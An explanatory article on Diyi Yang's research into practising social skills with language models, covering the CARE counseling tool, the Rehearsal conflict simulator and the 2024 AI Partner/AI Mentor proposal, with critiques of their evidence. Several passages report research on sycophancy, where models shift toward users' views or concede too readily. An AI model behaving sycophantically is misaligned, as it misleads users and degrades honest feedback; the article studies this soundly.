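# Diyi Yang's proposal for social skill training with large language models

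## The shortage of practice and the first CARE system (2023)

*Social Skill Training with Large Language Models* (April 2024), by Diyi Yang, Ziems, Held and three colleagues, proposed that people could learn to handle difficult conversations by practising them with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. One model, the AI Partner, would play the other person, and a second, the AI Mentor, would give feedback based on expert knowledge of the skill. Yang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, describes her work in Stanford Engineering's *Diyi Yang on language, computers, and societal impact* as building language technology to improve interactions between people and computers, and among people. The proposal drew on systems that Yang's group had already built, the first of which was CARE, a 2023 tool for volunteer counselors.

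### Why practice is scarce

Social skill training means teaching people to handle conversations well, for example by listening, showing empathy or resolving conflict. Explanation alone is rarely enough. Learners have to practise conversations, find out what went wrong and try again, but most never get the chance. Ziems and colleagues attribute this to the cost of formal programs and a shortage of coaches. Practising with a friend helps only if the friend already knows the skill, and some conversations are too risky to learn on the job. People with few professional contacts have the least access to these ways to learn.

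Trials in counseling and medicine have measured what expert-guided practice achieves and the resources it requires. Several concern motivational interviewing, in which a counselor helps people explore their mixed feelings about a change, such as giving up smoking, and leaves the decision to them. Beckman, Forsberg and colleagues (2017), in *The dissemination of motivational interviewing in Swedish county councils*, randomly assigned 174 practitioners either to a workshop alone or to a workshop plus six monthly half-hour telephone sessions with a supervisor. For each session, the trainee recorded a conversation with an actor. The supervisor scored it utterance by utterance, went through the scores with the trainee and turned passages into role-plays.

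Six months later, the supervised group had gained more skill than the other, but most participants fell short of the threshold for beginning proficiency. The participants were also a keen minority, since only 15 percent of the invited practitioners agreed to take part. The people scoring the recordings knew who had received supervision. The trial needed twelve supervisors, each with 120 hours of initial training in the scoring system.

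The evidence is less clear on how long the gains from a workshop last. *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills* cites a pilot study in which probation staff had lost their new skills three months after a two-day course. In the Swedish trial, both groups largely kept their new skills.

In role-play, somebody takes the part of the patient, customer or opponent while the learner practises. Medical schools often hire standardized patients, who are trained to play the same patient in the same way for every student. In *Cost-effectiveness of peer role play and standardized patients in undergraduate communication training* (2015), Bosse, Nickel and colleagues compared practice with standardized patients to practice with fellow students. The 69 medical students in the study were learning to counsel the parents of sick children. Those who practised with each other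 scored 81.6 percent in the final examination, and those who practised with standardized patients scored 78.0 percent. The peer course took 112 working hours, and the standardized-patient course took 172.

The 60-hour difference came entirely from the standardized patients' time in the training sessions. Tutors spent 86 hours in both cases. A cheaper practice partner therefore solves only part of the problem, because someone who knows the skill still has to watch and comment.

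Human actors are also less uniform than the word "standardized" suggests. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve medical students for *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different*, and one complained that the actors "answer too easily or become deliberately vague."

### Language models that play characters

Computer programs that play patients existed before today's language models, but the early ones followed scripts and could not handle unforeseen questions. With a language model, a designer can describe a character in the instructions, such as a lonely man estranged from his family, and the model will respond in that role to whatever the learner types.

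According to Gao and colleagues, learners often report that simulated patients talk like real ones but feel different. *The Average Patient* (2026) found that simulated psychiatric patients vary less than real people do, and that larger models and more careful instructions reduce the sameness but don't remove it.

A further weakness is sycophancy, which *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) defines as a language model's shift toward the view its user has expressed, whether or not that view is correct. One cause is that companies train chat models to give the kind of answer people prefer when comparing pairs of answers, and people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. *PARROT* (2025) summarises the research behind this explanation. It also summarises a comparison in which eleven models affirmed people asking for advice far more often than human advisers did.

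This habit makes a model a poor practice partner. Ryan Louie, a researcher in Yang's group, points out in Stanford HAI's *Using LLMs To Improve Workplace Social Skills* (2026) that a user will not learn to resolve a conflict by practicing with someone who is too cooperative. Similarly, a simulated patient who shares every worry in the first message gives the learner no reason to ask an open question.

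Telling a model not to flatter does not reliably prevent sycophancy. When Bhalla and Gligorić tried it on six models, sycophancy fell moderately, and in some cases the instruction backfired. Asking the models to consider first what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero. But those tests concern how a user phrases an assumption, which differs from a quarrel. SYCON Bench, one of the tests that *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) surveys, is closer to a quarrel because it tracks how quickly a model abandons its position when a user keeps pushing over several turns.

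### How the 2023 CARE worked

The first system from Yang's group avoided these difficulties because it had no artificial partner. It was a tool for volunteers at 7 Cups, a website where people in distress chat anonymously with a "listener". By February 2021 the site had more than 200,000 trained volunteers, who supported over a million people a month. Volunteers train for only 30 to 60 minutes and then take an exam, according to *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* (Shah et al., 2022). A volunteer who gets stuck can post an anonymous summary of the chat and wait for more experienced volunteers to comment.

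In *Helping the Helper*, Hsu, Shah and colleagues (2023) wanted to spare volunteers that wait. Their tool, CARE (not the 2025 system of the same name), appears as a panel in a practice chat and suggests what the volunteer might write next. It is an early example of what the 2024 proposal calls an AI Mentor.

The suggestions draw on eight strategies from motivational interviewing, including open questions, reflection, and affirming. In reflection, the counselor restates the person's implied meaning and feelings to them in other words. Affirming means complimenting the person, and Shah and colleagues give the example "This is such a big step forward!" A counselor using CARE would see the strategy's name in blue, with a draft reply of that kind beneath it.

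Three steps produce each set of suggestions:

1. Eight classifiers, one for each strategy, take the last five messages and estimate whether that strategy suits the next reply. Each is a version of BERT, a language model from 2018 that is good at sorting text.
2. DialoGPT, a model that writes dialogue, drafts a reply for each of the three likeliest strategies.
3. A filter removes drafts that contain abuse, heavy swearing or needless questions about personal details.

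The counselor therefore sees up to three drafts. Clicking one copies it into the text box, where the counselor can send it unchanged, rewrite it or delete it. The counselor can also ignore the drafts or hide the whole panel with a button.

The researchers had no expert judgments of which strategy suits which moment, so they assumed that the strategies in a chat were appropriate if the support seeker had rated it five stars out of five. They trained the models on some 20 million messages from such chats. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. It also brings back the problem of sycophancy, since a person in distress may well give five stars to a volunteer who always agreed with them.

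The classifiers matched what the real counselor had done in 66 percent of test cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. That is a modest score, although more than one strategy can suit the same moment, so a mismatch need not be bad advice. DialoGPT's drafts showed the intended strategy 78 percent of the time, but only 64 percent for reflection. This weakness matters because two of the five proficiency thresholds in the Swedish trial concern reflections.

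Both models are long outdated. Hsu and colleagues ruled out commercial systems such as ChatGPT because using them could have broken the data agreement with 7 Cups. Some of CARE's mistakes came directly from the five-message limit. For example, if those messages gave no hint of a person's gender, the model might assume one. Current models can take in a whole chat, so the study's error rates are a poor guide to a mentor built today, but its findings about people's behavior remain more relevant.

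### Fifteen counselors, thirty chats

The researchers recruited 15 volunteers from 7 Cups, all in the United States, whose experience ranged from five days to eight years. Each held two practice chats, one with CARE and one without, in random order. A researcher typed the other side of each chat from a loose script. In one script, a student dreads the medical school admission exam, and in another, the speaker's partner has spent three years unemployed and playing video games.

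Thirteen of the 15 counselors kept the panel open throughout. The counselors wrote 199 replies with suggestions in view and began 75 of them (38 percent) by clicking a suggestion. They sent 45 of those suggestions unchanged. In the other 30 replies, they typically kept nearly all of the suggested text and added about as much of their own.

The counselors' opinions of CARE were mostly favorable. Twelve liked the reminders of strategies, and ten said the drafts inspired better replies. But eight, about half, said the tool could disrupt their thinking. One explained that they constantly compared the suggestion with the reply they were already forming. Thirteen selected the counselor being new to the work as a situation where CARE helps more, which was the most common answer.

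Participants used the tool and most of them approved of it, but the study cannot show whether they learned anything. That would require comparing what a counselor writes once the suggestions are gone with what the same person, or a similar one, wrote before. The order of the chats was random, so seven of the 15 had their unaided chat after practising with CARE. But nobody scored the skill in either chat, and a single conversation each from seven people would have been weak evidence anyway. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether click rates reflect learning, and they recommend that later studies measure the effect on trainees and on the people they support.

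The writing itself was compared only by length. Replies written with suggestions in view had a median of 77 characters, compared with 61 for the other replies. Longer replies are not necessarily better, and the comparison is also uneven. CARE offers no suggestions until a chat contains five messages, so the other replies include the opening greetings of every chat, which are short with or without a tool.

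Ten of the 15 counselors had been on the site for two years or more, so the findings about newcomers are largely predictions by experienced counselors about other people. Ziems and colleagues wrote in 2024 that CARE "significantly helps novice counselors respond to challenging situations," but the study supports only the weaker claim that experienced counselors expected it to.

### What the unchanged replies can show

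Overreliance means depending on an AI system so much that one's own judgement or skill suffers. Counselors sent a suggestion unchanged in 45 of the 199 replies they sent with suggestions in view, or 23 percent, and wrote or edited the rest themselves. This counts against the simplest worry, that people would click their way through the chat. Still, those 45 are a majority of the 75 replies that used a suggestion, which could be a warning sign.

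The figure is otherwise hard to interpret, because clicks made for very different reasons look the same in the log. One counselor described checking the panel for what they were about to type anyway and clicking to save time. Another used it only when they didn't know what to say. The first counselor only avoided some typing, while the second may have skipped the moments from which a learner has most to gain. The edited replies are also ambiguous, given how much of each draft survived.

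A better test would slip in some poor suggestions and count how many people send them. One participant who noticed drafts that did not fit thought the average listener would know not to click on them. That is plausible for someone with years of practice, but the tool is for newcomers with an hour of training.

In the final version of their paper, from 2025, Hsu and colleagues warn that users may come to depend on CARE and feel uncomfortable without it in real conversations, and that blind reliance on AI can lead to "cognitive atrophy". They advise using such tools only alongside existing training. They also suggest warnings, clear reminders that CARE will not be available in an actual chat, and "cognitive forcing functions", which are design features that make users think before they accept a suggestion. The version they tested did not make counselors pause before sending a draft.

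They also worry that practice may not match real conversations with people in distress, which are less predictable than a script and often longer. Harmful or biased drafts could get past the filter, and two of the 15 counselors reported seeing harmful content occasionally or frequently. Turning the prototype into a working service would raise privacy questions. Counselors who practise with CARE's eight strategies might also neglect others.

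The researchers did not examine long-term effects on counselors' skills or on the mental health of the people they support. They tested only two topics, anxiety and relationship stress, and only in English. Every practice chat with CARE still needed a person to type the other side.

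## Rehearsal: practising conflict with a simulated opponent (2023–2024)

The next system from Yang's group was *Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023), in which people practise arguments by text with a simulated opponent and get feedback after each message. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, plays the opponent and writes the feedback. Rehearsal already combines what the 2024 proposal calls an AI Partner and an AI Mentor.

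A simulated opponent is little use for practice if it never gives way or is too cooperative. To avoid both extremes, the researchers made GPT-4 follow a theory that professional trainers use when they role-play disputes.

### Interests, rights and power

The theory, Interests-Rights-Power (IRP), comes from a 1988 book by Ury, Brett and Goldberg. It sorts statements in a dispute by what they appeal to. Interests are the needs and worries of either side. Rights are rules, contracts and ideas of fairness. Power is the ability to punish the other person for refusing, and people use it mainly through threats.

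Rehearsal uses a longer list of eight strategies, taken from *Breaking the Bonds of Reciprocity in Negotiation* (Brett, Shapiro and Lytle, 1998). The examples below are illustrations set in one of Rehearsal's practice scenarios. A customer called Casey has used a blender for over a week and angrily demands a refund. The learner plays the complaints clerk, who has already overspent this week's refund budget.

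| Group | Strategy | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Interests | Mentions or asks about needs and worries | "What do you need a blender for?" |
| Cooperative | Positive Expectations | Points to common goals | "I'm sure we can sort this out together." |
| Cooperative | Proposal | Suggests a concrete solution | "I could exchange it for another model." |
| Cooperative | Concession | Gives ground in response to a proposal | "All right, an exchange would do." |
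| Neutral | Facts | Gives or requests information | "When did it stop working?" |
| Neutral | Procedural | Opens or organises the conversation | "Hello, do you have a minute to go through this?" |
| Competitive | Rights | Appeals to rules or fairness | "Store policy doesn't allow returns." |
| Competitive | Power | Threatens or coerces | "Refund me or I'll get you fired." |

People tend to answer a threat with a threat. Brett and colleagues found that the more often negotiators traded hostile messages, the more lopsided the result tended to be, and that several kinds of reply could break the cycle. Rehearsal's advice to talk about interests and avoid threats and appeals to rules follows from these findings.

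Rights and power can still be useful, and *The Strategic Use of Interests, Rights, and Power To Resolve Disputes* (Lytle, Brett and Shapiro, 1999) discusses when and how negotiators can use them effectively. An employee whose boss is breaking a contract may do well to mention the contract. But Rehearsal teaches a simpler lesson, and its designers treated every use of Rights or Power in their trial as a bad sign.

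### One dispute, step by step

The learner watches a short video on IRP and then picks one of 12 prepared disputes or describes a new one. In the paper's main example, an employee faces an angry customer. A round goes like this:

1. The customer writes first and threatens to involve management. Every dispute starts at the worst point on a five-point scale of how likely the conflict is to calm down, which pushes GPT-4 toward a hostile opening.
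2. The employee has to type the name of the strategy the customer has just used, in this case Power. After two wrong answers, the program offers multiple choice.
3. The employee replies by criticising the customer's tone. GPT-4 compares this message with definitions and examples of the strategies and labels it Power too.
4. GPT-4 writes alternative replies that use other strategies. One might ask why the customer is so upset, which counts as Interests.
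5. GPT-4 predicts how the customer would answer each alternative, and scores the result from 1 (the conflict is most likely to escalate) to 5 (least likely).
6. The employee compares the scores, can read a predicted answer by pressing a fast-forward button, and decides which message to send.

GPT-4 bases each new round on a record that includes the messages chosen so far and their scores. Including the earlier scores should keep the customer's mood from swinging wildly between messages. The dispute ends when the score suggests that escalation has become unlikely. In the example, the employee reaches that point by finding out why the customer is angry and working toward a compromise.

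The researchers call their method IRP prompting. Its main idea is that GPT-4 picks the customer's strategy first and only then writes a message to fit it:

P(strategy | context), then P(message | strategy, context)

The vertical bar means "given", and the context includes the situation, the conversation so far and the earlier scores. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability of that strategy and that message together, so the split makes no mathematical difference. In practice, it means GPT-4 chooses one of eight strategies before it writes the message. Without that step, it picks from an enormous number of possible replies, many of them useless for practice.

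For the alternatives in step 4, the program sets the strategy and uses GPT-4 only to write the message. This would be hard to do without a theory that lists the ways replies can differ.

### Why plain prompting gives in too soon

The feedback depends on GPT-4 labelling messages correctly. To test this, two of the paper's authors exchanged messages with the system over 100 turns, writing each message to fit a randomly chosen strategy and checking whether GPT-4 identified it. Average accuracy was 82 percent across the seven strategies with a reported result (Procedural has none). It ranged from 93 percent for Rights to 66 percent for Interests, the strategy learners most need to master. Most errors confused Interests with Positive Expectations. Both are cooperative, so the harm to learners is probably small. But messages written to illustrate a strategy are presumably easier to label than the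 ones learners write.

People find this sorting difficult as well. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same scheme to role-played disputes between people. Its annotators agreed so little that they switched from labelling messages to judging whether labels from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, were right. By this measure GPT-4o was 81 percent accurate, though annotators who see a label first may be inclined to accept it.

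The two authors of *Rehearsal* also compared the full system with three reduced versions. One chose strategies but kept no scores. Another kept scores but knew nothing of the strategies. The last was plain prompting, in which GPT-4 received only the situation and the conversation so far. At each turn, the raters saw a reply from every version, without knowing which was which, and ranked them by how well they matched what an expert trainer might write. TrueSkill, a rating method for players of multiplayer games, turned the rankings into scores:

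| Version | TrueSkill score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 28.64 |
| Scores only | 25.63 |
| Strategies only | 24.08 |
| Plain prompting | 21.17 |

With plain prompting, the simulated opponent gave in too soon, offering solutions early in the conversation even when the user had offered none. A learner could therefore have appeared to succeed with almost any approach. Shaikh and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy. Having GPT-4 choose a strategy first did not fix the problem, because it moved to cooperative strategies early on.

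Keeping scores without strategies caused the opposite problem. The score rarely rose, and the opponent stayed about as angry as it had been at the start, however well the user behaved. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 could not tell which messages should change the score. In the full system, GPT-4 first identifies the kind of move the user has made, which gives it a basis for raising the score or leaving it alone.

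These differences took time to appear, so a short demonstration could easily miss them. In the first three turns, plain prompting ranked about as well as the full system. For the last three messages, the researchers gave a version 1 point for each first place, ½ for each second, ⅓ for each third and ¼ for each last. The full system averaged 0.82 and plain prompting 0.29, which means plain prompting usually came third or last.

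The raters had helped design the system and knew how they wanted the opponent to behave, which weakens this test. *Simulating Couple Conflict* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for planning before writing. It presents a simulated couple for training therapists, with a controller that determines which of six stages the session has reached, such as escalation or de-escalation, before either partner speaks. Twenty-one licensed therapists, who did not know which version they were using, rated this version more realistic than one based on prompts alone. The prompt-only version also lacked instructions for a common pattern in which one partner criticises and the other withdraws, so the stages may not explain all of the difference.

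### Newer models as opponents

Newer models are still too cooperative unless instructed otherwise. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 continue excerpts from real meetings and debates for 30 turns. Another model rated each continuation on a ten-point scale for how collaborative it was. The real continuations averaged 5.7, while the models' averaged between 8.6 and 9.9.

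The researchers then listed ten kinds of awkward behavior, such as interrupting and dodging questions, and asked the models to produce them at the same rate as in the conversation so far. When writing one turn at a time, GPT-4.1 dropped to 1.3 and Claude Opus 4 to 1.4, far below the human average. As with Rehearsal's reduced versions, the models were either too easy or too difficult. But these models wrote every speaker's part, so the results may not apply to a simulated opponent facing a real person.

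The meaning of "agreeable" also matters. *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) collected thousands of role-played customer service disputes designed to make people angry. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) had pairs of models with assigned personalities act out the same dispute. All four models tested expressed more anger than people did, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet expressed the most.

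Yet when the group compared strategies in their 2026 paper, the models generally made concessions earlier than people did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet strongly favored calming things down, while GPT-4o mini escalated readily. Since a model can evidently sound furious and still give in, anyone testing a simulated opponent should look more at what it takes to win a concession than at how angry the messages sound.

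### The trial with forty people

To test whether people learn from Rehearsal, Shaikh and colleagues recruited 40 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone had up to 25 minutes to study a four-minute video on IRP and a list of the strategies with examples. Half could also use that time to practise three disputes with Rehearsal.

After a quiz, each participant had a text chat with one of the paper's authors. The author played a boss who is annoyed that the participant plans to turn down a promotion, a scenario that nobody had practised. The author did not know who had used Rehearsal, and always opened with a hostile message, retaliated against hostile replies, and yielded after repeated cooperative ones. Each side sent ten messages.

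Two authors then labelled every message with its main strategy. The table gives the average uses per participant for the four strategies with reported averages. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if Rehearsal had no effect.

| Strategy | Lecture only | Lecture and Rehearsal | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | 1.5 | 3.0 | below 0.001 |
| Proposal | 1.5 | 2.9 | about 0.001 |
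| Power | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.028 |
| Rights | 0.5 | about 0 | 0.043 |

The paper's headline claim of a 67 percent reduction in competitive strategies comes from the difference in Power. The figure compares two groups after training and does not measure a fall in anyone's use of threats over time. The other headline claim, a doubling of cooperative strategies, is true of Interests and Proposal, but the groups did not differ significantly in their use of Positive Expectations or Concession.

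In the quiz, people had to name the strategy behind a message, sometimes from memory and sometimes from a list. Those who had practised scored 13.8 out of 20 and the others 11.3, but the difference was not significant. The researchers conclude that Rehearsal builds "street knowledge" more than "book knowledge". That may be right, but 20 people per group are too few to rule out a real difference, and the result for choosing from a list (p = 0.053) just missed the usual 0.05 threshold.

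At the start and end of the study, participants also filled in a questionnaire about how they handle conflict. By the end, both groups reported less compromising and problem-solving and more forcing, which means insisting on their own way. The Rehearsal group reported more forcing than the lecture group, even though it had made fewer threats. Shaikh and colleagues think that training gave people a more realistic view of themselves, and that practice made them better at noticing when they were being forceful. Receiving ten messages from a hostile boss might also have made everyone's answers less cooperative, but that would not explain the difference between the groups.

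Practice did not change everyone. Two people in the Rehearsal group did well in the quiz but used Interests only once in the final chat. One explained that they were stubborn by nature and, once the other person had been rude, "did not want them to get their way."

### How solid the results are

The researchers tested eight strategies. If the tests were independent and Rehearsal had no effect, there would still be about a one in three chance of at least one falsely "significant" result. A common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests (0.05 / 8 = 0.00625). Shaikh and colleagues reported a correction of this kind for the ranking of the four versions, but not for the trial. If the Bonferroni correction is applied to the trial, only the results for Interests and Proposal remain significant, which excludes the result behind the headline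 figure of 67 percent.

The drop in Power may still be real, since the researchers had predicted it and the Bonferroni correction is strict. The results are also connected, because each person sent only ten messages and each message counted toward one strategy, so someone who talked more about interests had fewer messages left for threats. The trial is good evidence that people who practised made more cooperative moves, and weaker evidence that they made fewer threats.

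A bigger problem is that the lecture group had no practice. They might have done as well if they had rehearsed with a friend or written replies to an imaginary boss. They may also have spent less time preparing, because participants could stop studying whenever they liked. The trial also can't separate the effect of the simulated opponent from that of the feedback, which later studies were designed to do.

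An author played the boss, which could have biased the trial, but the author did not know who had practised, and a statistical check found no significant difference in how the boss answered the two groups. However, the boss behaved as IRP predicts, rewarding the same strategies that the program teaches. The trial therefore measured whether people used those strategies, but not whether they settle disputes with people who don't know the theory.

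The final chat also came straight after the training. Transfer means using a trained skill outside the training, with real people or after time has passed, and Shaikh and colleagues claim only the kind closest to the training. *FaciliTrain* (2026), which presents a program for practising group discussions, overstates this result by citing Rehearsal as evidence that such practice "transfers to real-world outcomes". A real person played the boss, but the quarrel was a role-play, and the researchers did not study how participants handled their own disputes.

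### Scripted quarrels and disputes in bad faith

Because GPT-4 writes each message to fit a strategy, the opponent can sound scripted. A message based on Rights may contain "That's not fair!", and a proposal may begin with "I propose". GPT-4 also invents facts, such as whether somebody was late, to support an argument. Human trainers invent facts too, but they can choose to do so when it helps the exercise.

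Within each scenario, the simulated quarrels are similar and formal in style. Participants probably did not notice this because they had only a few conversations each, but someone who practised for weeks might. The researchers also discuss stereotypes, the gap between simulation and reality, and the effect on trainers' jobs, all of which come up again in the 2024 proposal.

IRP assumes that both sides are willing to settle. Some people will not change their position, and some disputes are dangerous enough that the best response is to leave. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that future systems should recognise such cases and warn the learner. Without a warning, practice could do harm, because a learner who has only practised against opponents who soften after a few considerate messages may keep trying with somebody who never will.

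The researchers also call IRP a Eurocentric theory and note that ways of handling conflict differ between cultures. Everyone in their trial lived in the United States and spoke fluent English. Hale and colleagues collected disputes from more than 75 countries. Their first analysis supports the idea that expressions of anger lead to escalation, but they also found cultural differences in how people express emotion. A reply that GPT-4 labels as a threat might be ordinary bluntness to some of the people a learner will meet.

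## The 2024 proposal: an AI Partner, an AI Mentor and their risks

CARE and Rehearsal, both from 2023, each taught one skill. In April 2024, Diyi Yang, Caleb Ziems, William Held, Omar Shaikh, Michael Bernstein and John Mitchell proposed a general design for teaching many skills, which they called APAM, short for AI Partner, AI Mentor. Their position paper reports no experiment of its own. It argues for a direction of research, with support from earlier systems and research on human training.

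### What the two models have to do

Yang and her co-authors want a Partner to be consistent, plausible and instructive. A consistent Partner playing a patient doesn't mention a brother and later claim to be an only child. A plausible Partner reacts as a person in that situation might. An instructive Partner gives the learner chances to use the skill. A plausible Partner may not do this, since a real patient might talk about football for an hour.

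A Mentor needs domain expertise, which means basing its advice on an established theory of the skill, such as motivational interviewing. It also needs awareness of context, so that its advice fits the conversation and the learner. Its feedback must also be effective, which depends on its timing, tone and level of detail as well as its accuracy.

Building a system takes four steps:

1. Work out the social process behind the skill.
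2. Design a Partner whose conversations take the learner through that process.
3. Create a Mentor that gives feedback suited to the learner.
4. Put both into a simulated setting where people can practise safely, and compare how they do with and without it.

One case in the paper's table of uses is a novice therapist learning active listening. The Partner is a simulated patient and the Mentor an expert counselor. In step 1, the designers would break active listening into behaviors such as reflecting feelings and asking open questions. In step 2, they might write a patient who mentions in passing that her parents prefer her sister, and says more only if asked. The learner might advise her to talk to her parents, and she might answer "I guess." The Mentor from step 3 could then point out that the learner gave advice before knowing what was wrong, and offer a reflection to try instead. Step 4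 would test whether people trained this way listen better than others.

"Social Skill Training with Large Language Models" also cites GPTeach, in which trainee teaching assistants practise with simulated students, and Hailey, which makes peer supporters' messages more empathetic by rewording them.

### Matching the use to the system

Language models can converse on almost any topic without special programming, but the same flexibility makes them hard to control. The authors therefore warn against using them in therapy or mental health crises beyond what a system can safely handle. Their plan for safe deployment ranks Partners and Mentors by capability and matches the use to the level:

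| Capability | AI Partner | AI Mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A "rubber duck" to talk at | Rewords the learner's message |
| Middle | An untrained peer who plays the role | Suggests replies based on theory |
| High | A standardized partner, like the standardized patients of medical schools | Gives structured feedback |

Some programmers find their mistakes by explaining their code to a rubber duck, because explaining forces them to think. Yang and her co-authors similarly argue that imperfect simulations can still teach. Even with a flawed Partner and a Mentor whose advice is rather rigid, learners would explore, reflect and notice where they struggle.

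Unlike the duck, a Partner answers, and learners adapt to its answers, including the unrealistic ones. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) had novice counselors practise on the 2025 CARE, with or without feedback. Those who practised without feedback made fewer inappropriate suggestions but also came to show less empathy. The researchers had instructed the simulated patients to resist suggestions, so continuing to offer them didn't work. Empathy didn't change how the patients responded either, and the learners gradually showed less of it. The patient in the final chat was also less open about emotions, which may explain part of the decline in empathy.

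So the argument holds only for some flaws. Stilted grammar in a patient probably does little harm, but a patient who responds to kindness and coldness in the same way can make a learner worse, at least without a Mentor to correct the impression.

Louie and colleagues used only simulated patients that other counselors had rated at least 6 out of 7 for readiness as training partners. This standard is more definite than the one in the 2024 plan, which describes its levels in words and sets no pass marks. Yet patients who did not respond to empathy still met it. Before treating a Partner as standardized, a developer would need to test how its answers change with the quality of the learner's technique.

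### Which obstacles have eased

In 2024, Yang and her coauthors expected trouble with long conversations, with characters who contradict themselves and with models that stray from the expert theory they are meant to follow. Keeping a model in character has proved easier than making it seem authentic. In *Roleplay-doh* (2024), also from Yang's group, 25 counselors recreated difficult past cases as simulated patients. Given only a description of the case, GPT-4 scored 6.3 out of 7 for staying in role but 5.2 for authenticity.

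To improve on this, the counselors commented on the patient's replies, and the tool turned their comments into written rules, such as being skeptical about help at first. GPT-4 then checked each reply against the rules and rewrote it if necessary. The counselors who had created the rules rated the patient 0.8 points more authentic with them. Five counselors who compared transcripts without knowing which version was which saw a smaller gain of 0.3 points. In a test on 40 moments where the simulation had gone wrong, experts found six of the replies awkward without the checking step and one with it.

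The simulated patients in the 2025 CARE study came from this work and ran on GPT-4o. Of the 94 participants, 88 to 92 rated each patient authentic. That is a good result for chats of 10 to 20 minutes, although most participants had little experience with real patients. Designers have also gained more control over how a conversation develops. *GenAI for Social Work Field Education* (2026) presents a simulated client who becomes more willing to change in stages, and the program determines when the client is ready for the next stage.

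Feedback that makes sense over a whole conversation has been harder to produce. Some users of the 2025 CARE noticed that it repeated itself, or recommended what it had just told them not to do. It told one user that they were "assuming" the patient's feelings when the patient had stated them outright. Yang and her co-authors had foreseen something like this, noting that people check their understanding as a conversation goes on, whereas models trained to answer single requests tend to fill the gaps with assumptions.

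But the Mentor in the 2025 CARE was a version of Llama 2, a small model from 2023, which the researchers had trained further on feedback from therapy supervisors. They chose it partly because it can run without sending therapy conversations to an outside company. Its lapses are therefore weak evidence about how a Mentor built on a current model would behave. The tendency to be too cooperative is more persistent, since Kamoi and colleagues still found it in GPT-5.1.

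Expert labor is another bottleneck. In April 2026, Louie told Stanford HAI that creating Partners and Mentors for a new use still takes a lot of careful work with specialists, and that matching the difficulty to each learner was future work. *SocialCoach* (2026) likewise reports the lack of a unified framework for many skills, with practice that adapts to the learner. The paper presents a system to fill that gap, which gave the researchers some reason to stress it.

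Experts also disagree about what a good simulation is. In *Roleplay-doh*, counselors wanted 12 of the simulated patients to ask for advice, but three to share their feelings without looking for solutions. A better model can't settle this disagreement, because both kinds of patient exist. Letting teachers and learners adjust a system themselves, as the 2024 paper suggests, seems better than trying to create one correct patient.

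### Promised benefits

The proposal's main promise is to give more people access to social skill training. People learn many social skills informally from those around them, so a child whose family and friends lack a skill may never learn it. Yang and her co-authors hope that free or cheap practice could break this pattern. Yang made the same case in Stanford University's *How Stanford researchers design reliable, human-focused AI systems* (2025), saying that most people lack "the resources or the social capital" to learn such skills.

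Nobody had measured this benefit when the paper came out. The volunteers who tried the 2023 version of CARE already belonged to a counseling site, and the participants in Rehearsal's trial were paid. Neither study shows whether people without money or connections would find such a tool, keep using it and gain as much as others. Yang and her coauthors think AI alone is unlikely to solve educational and social inequality.

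The claim that practice is safe is easier to accept without evidence, in the narrow sense that a clumsy reply to a simulated patient hurts no real patient. The effects on later work with real patients are less certain. *Roleplay-doh* warns that counselors could become overconfident through practice with AI patients and then fail to help people with real problems.

Yang and her coauthors also want people to learn the skill themselves instead of depending on AI to write their messages. The trial of Rehearsal offers some evidence that people have the skill minutes after training, but it remained unclear whether the skill lasts.

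The case for some of the wider benefits rests on long chains of reasoning. For example, Yang and her co-authors suggest that learning to manage stress through APAM could lead to healthier lives, and cite a 2006 study of stress management after breast cancer treatment. That study did not involve language models, so it supports the value of the skill but doesn't show whether an AI Partner can teach it.

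### How the authors wanted to test them

The paper's evaluation plan separates the quality of a system's output from its effect on users. Researchers can judge output with automatic scores, expert rankings or counts of how often users accept a suggestion, as Hsu and colleagues did for CARE (2023). For effects on users, the plan lists changes in behavior, test scores and self-efficacy (a person's own rating of how well they can perform a skill). It also lists wages and employment, both soon after training and in the long run, along with health, risk-taking and trust in others.

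They use Rehearsal as the example for the first three. For wages, they had to cite ordinary training programs, such as vocational courses in Colombia, because nobody had followed users of an AI system for long enough. They call for real-world trials once early users find a system satisfactory, with broader measures at each stage of its release. They also want future users to help design systems from the start and outside auditors to have access throughout.

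A case in Stanford HAI's *LLMs Aren't Ready for Prime Time. Fixing Them Will Be Hard* shows why it isn't enough to judge a model's output by reading it. The psychologist David Yeager and his colleagues had a language model write a speech to ease pupils' anxiety about mathematics. The speech sounded like something a teacher would say, and a reader might well have approved it, but it did not reduce the anxiety. After further training on speeches by expert teachers, the model wrote speeches with about 80 percent of the benefit of the teachers' own.

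### The named risks and their remedies

The paper lists three concerns: stereotypes, the gap between simulation and reality, and jobs. It covers overreliance in one sentence under the second concern and mentions hallucination, where a model makes up facts, outside the list. The *Rehearsal* paper lists the same three concerns.

**Stereotypes.** If the instructions say only "a boss", a model may default to a white man. Yang and colleagues recommend that designers encourage users to specify characteristics such as gender, and that systems warn users when a character drifts toward caricature. Specifying characteristics works against the default, but it could replace one stereotype with another, because models also produce caricatures when the instructions mention broad characteristics such as race and gender, as Yang and colleagues note. Detailed characters based on real cases, like the patients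 in *Roleplay-doh*, are probably a better remedy. These have their own bias. Louie and colleagues point out that professionals wrote the patients and might describe a problem differently from the people who live with it.

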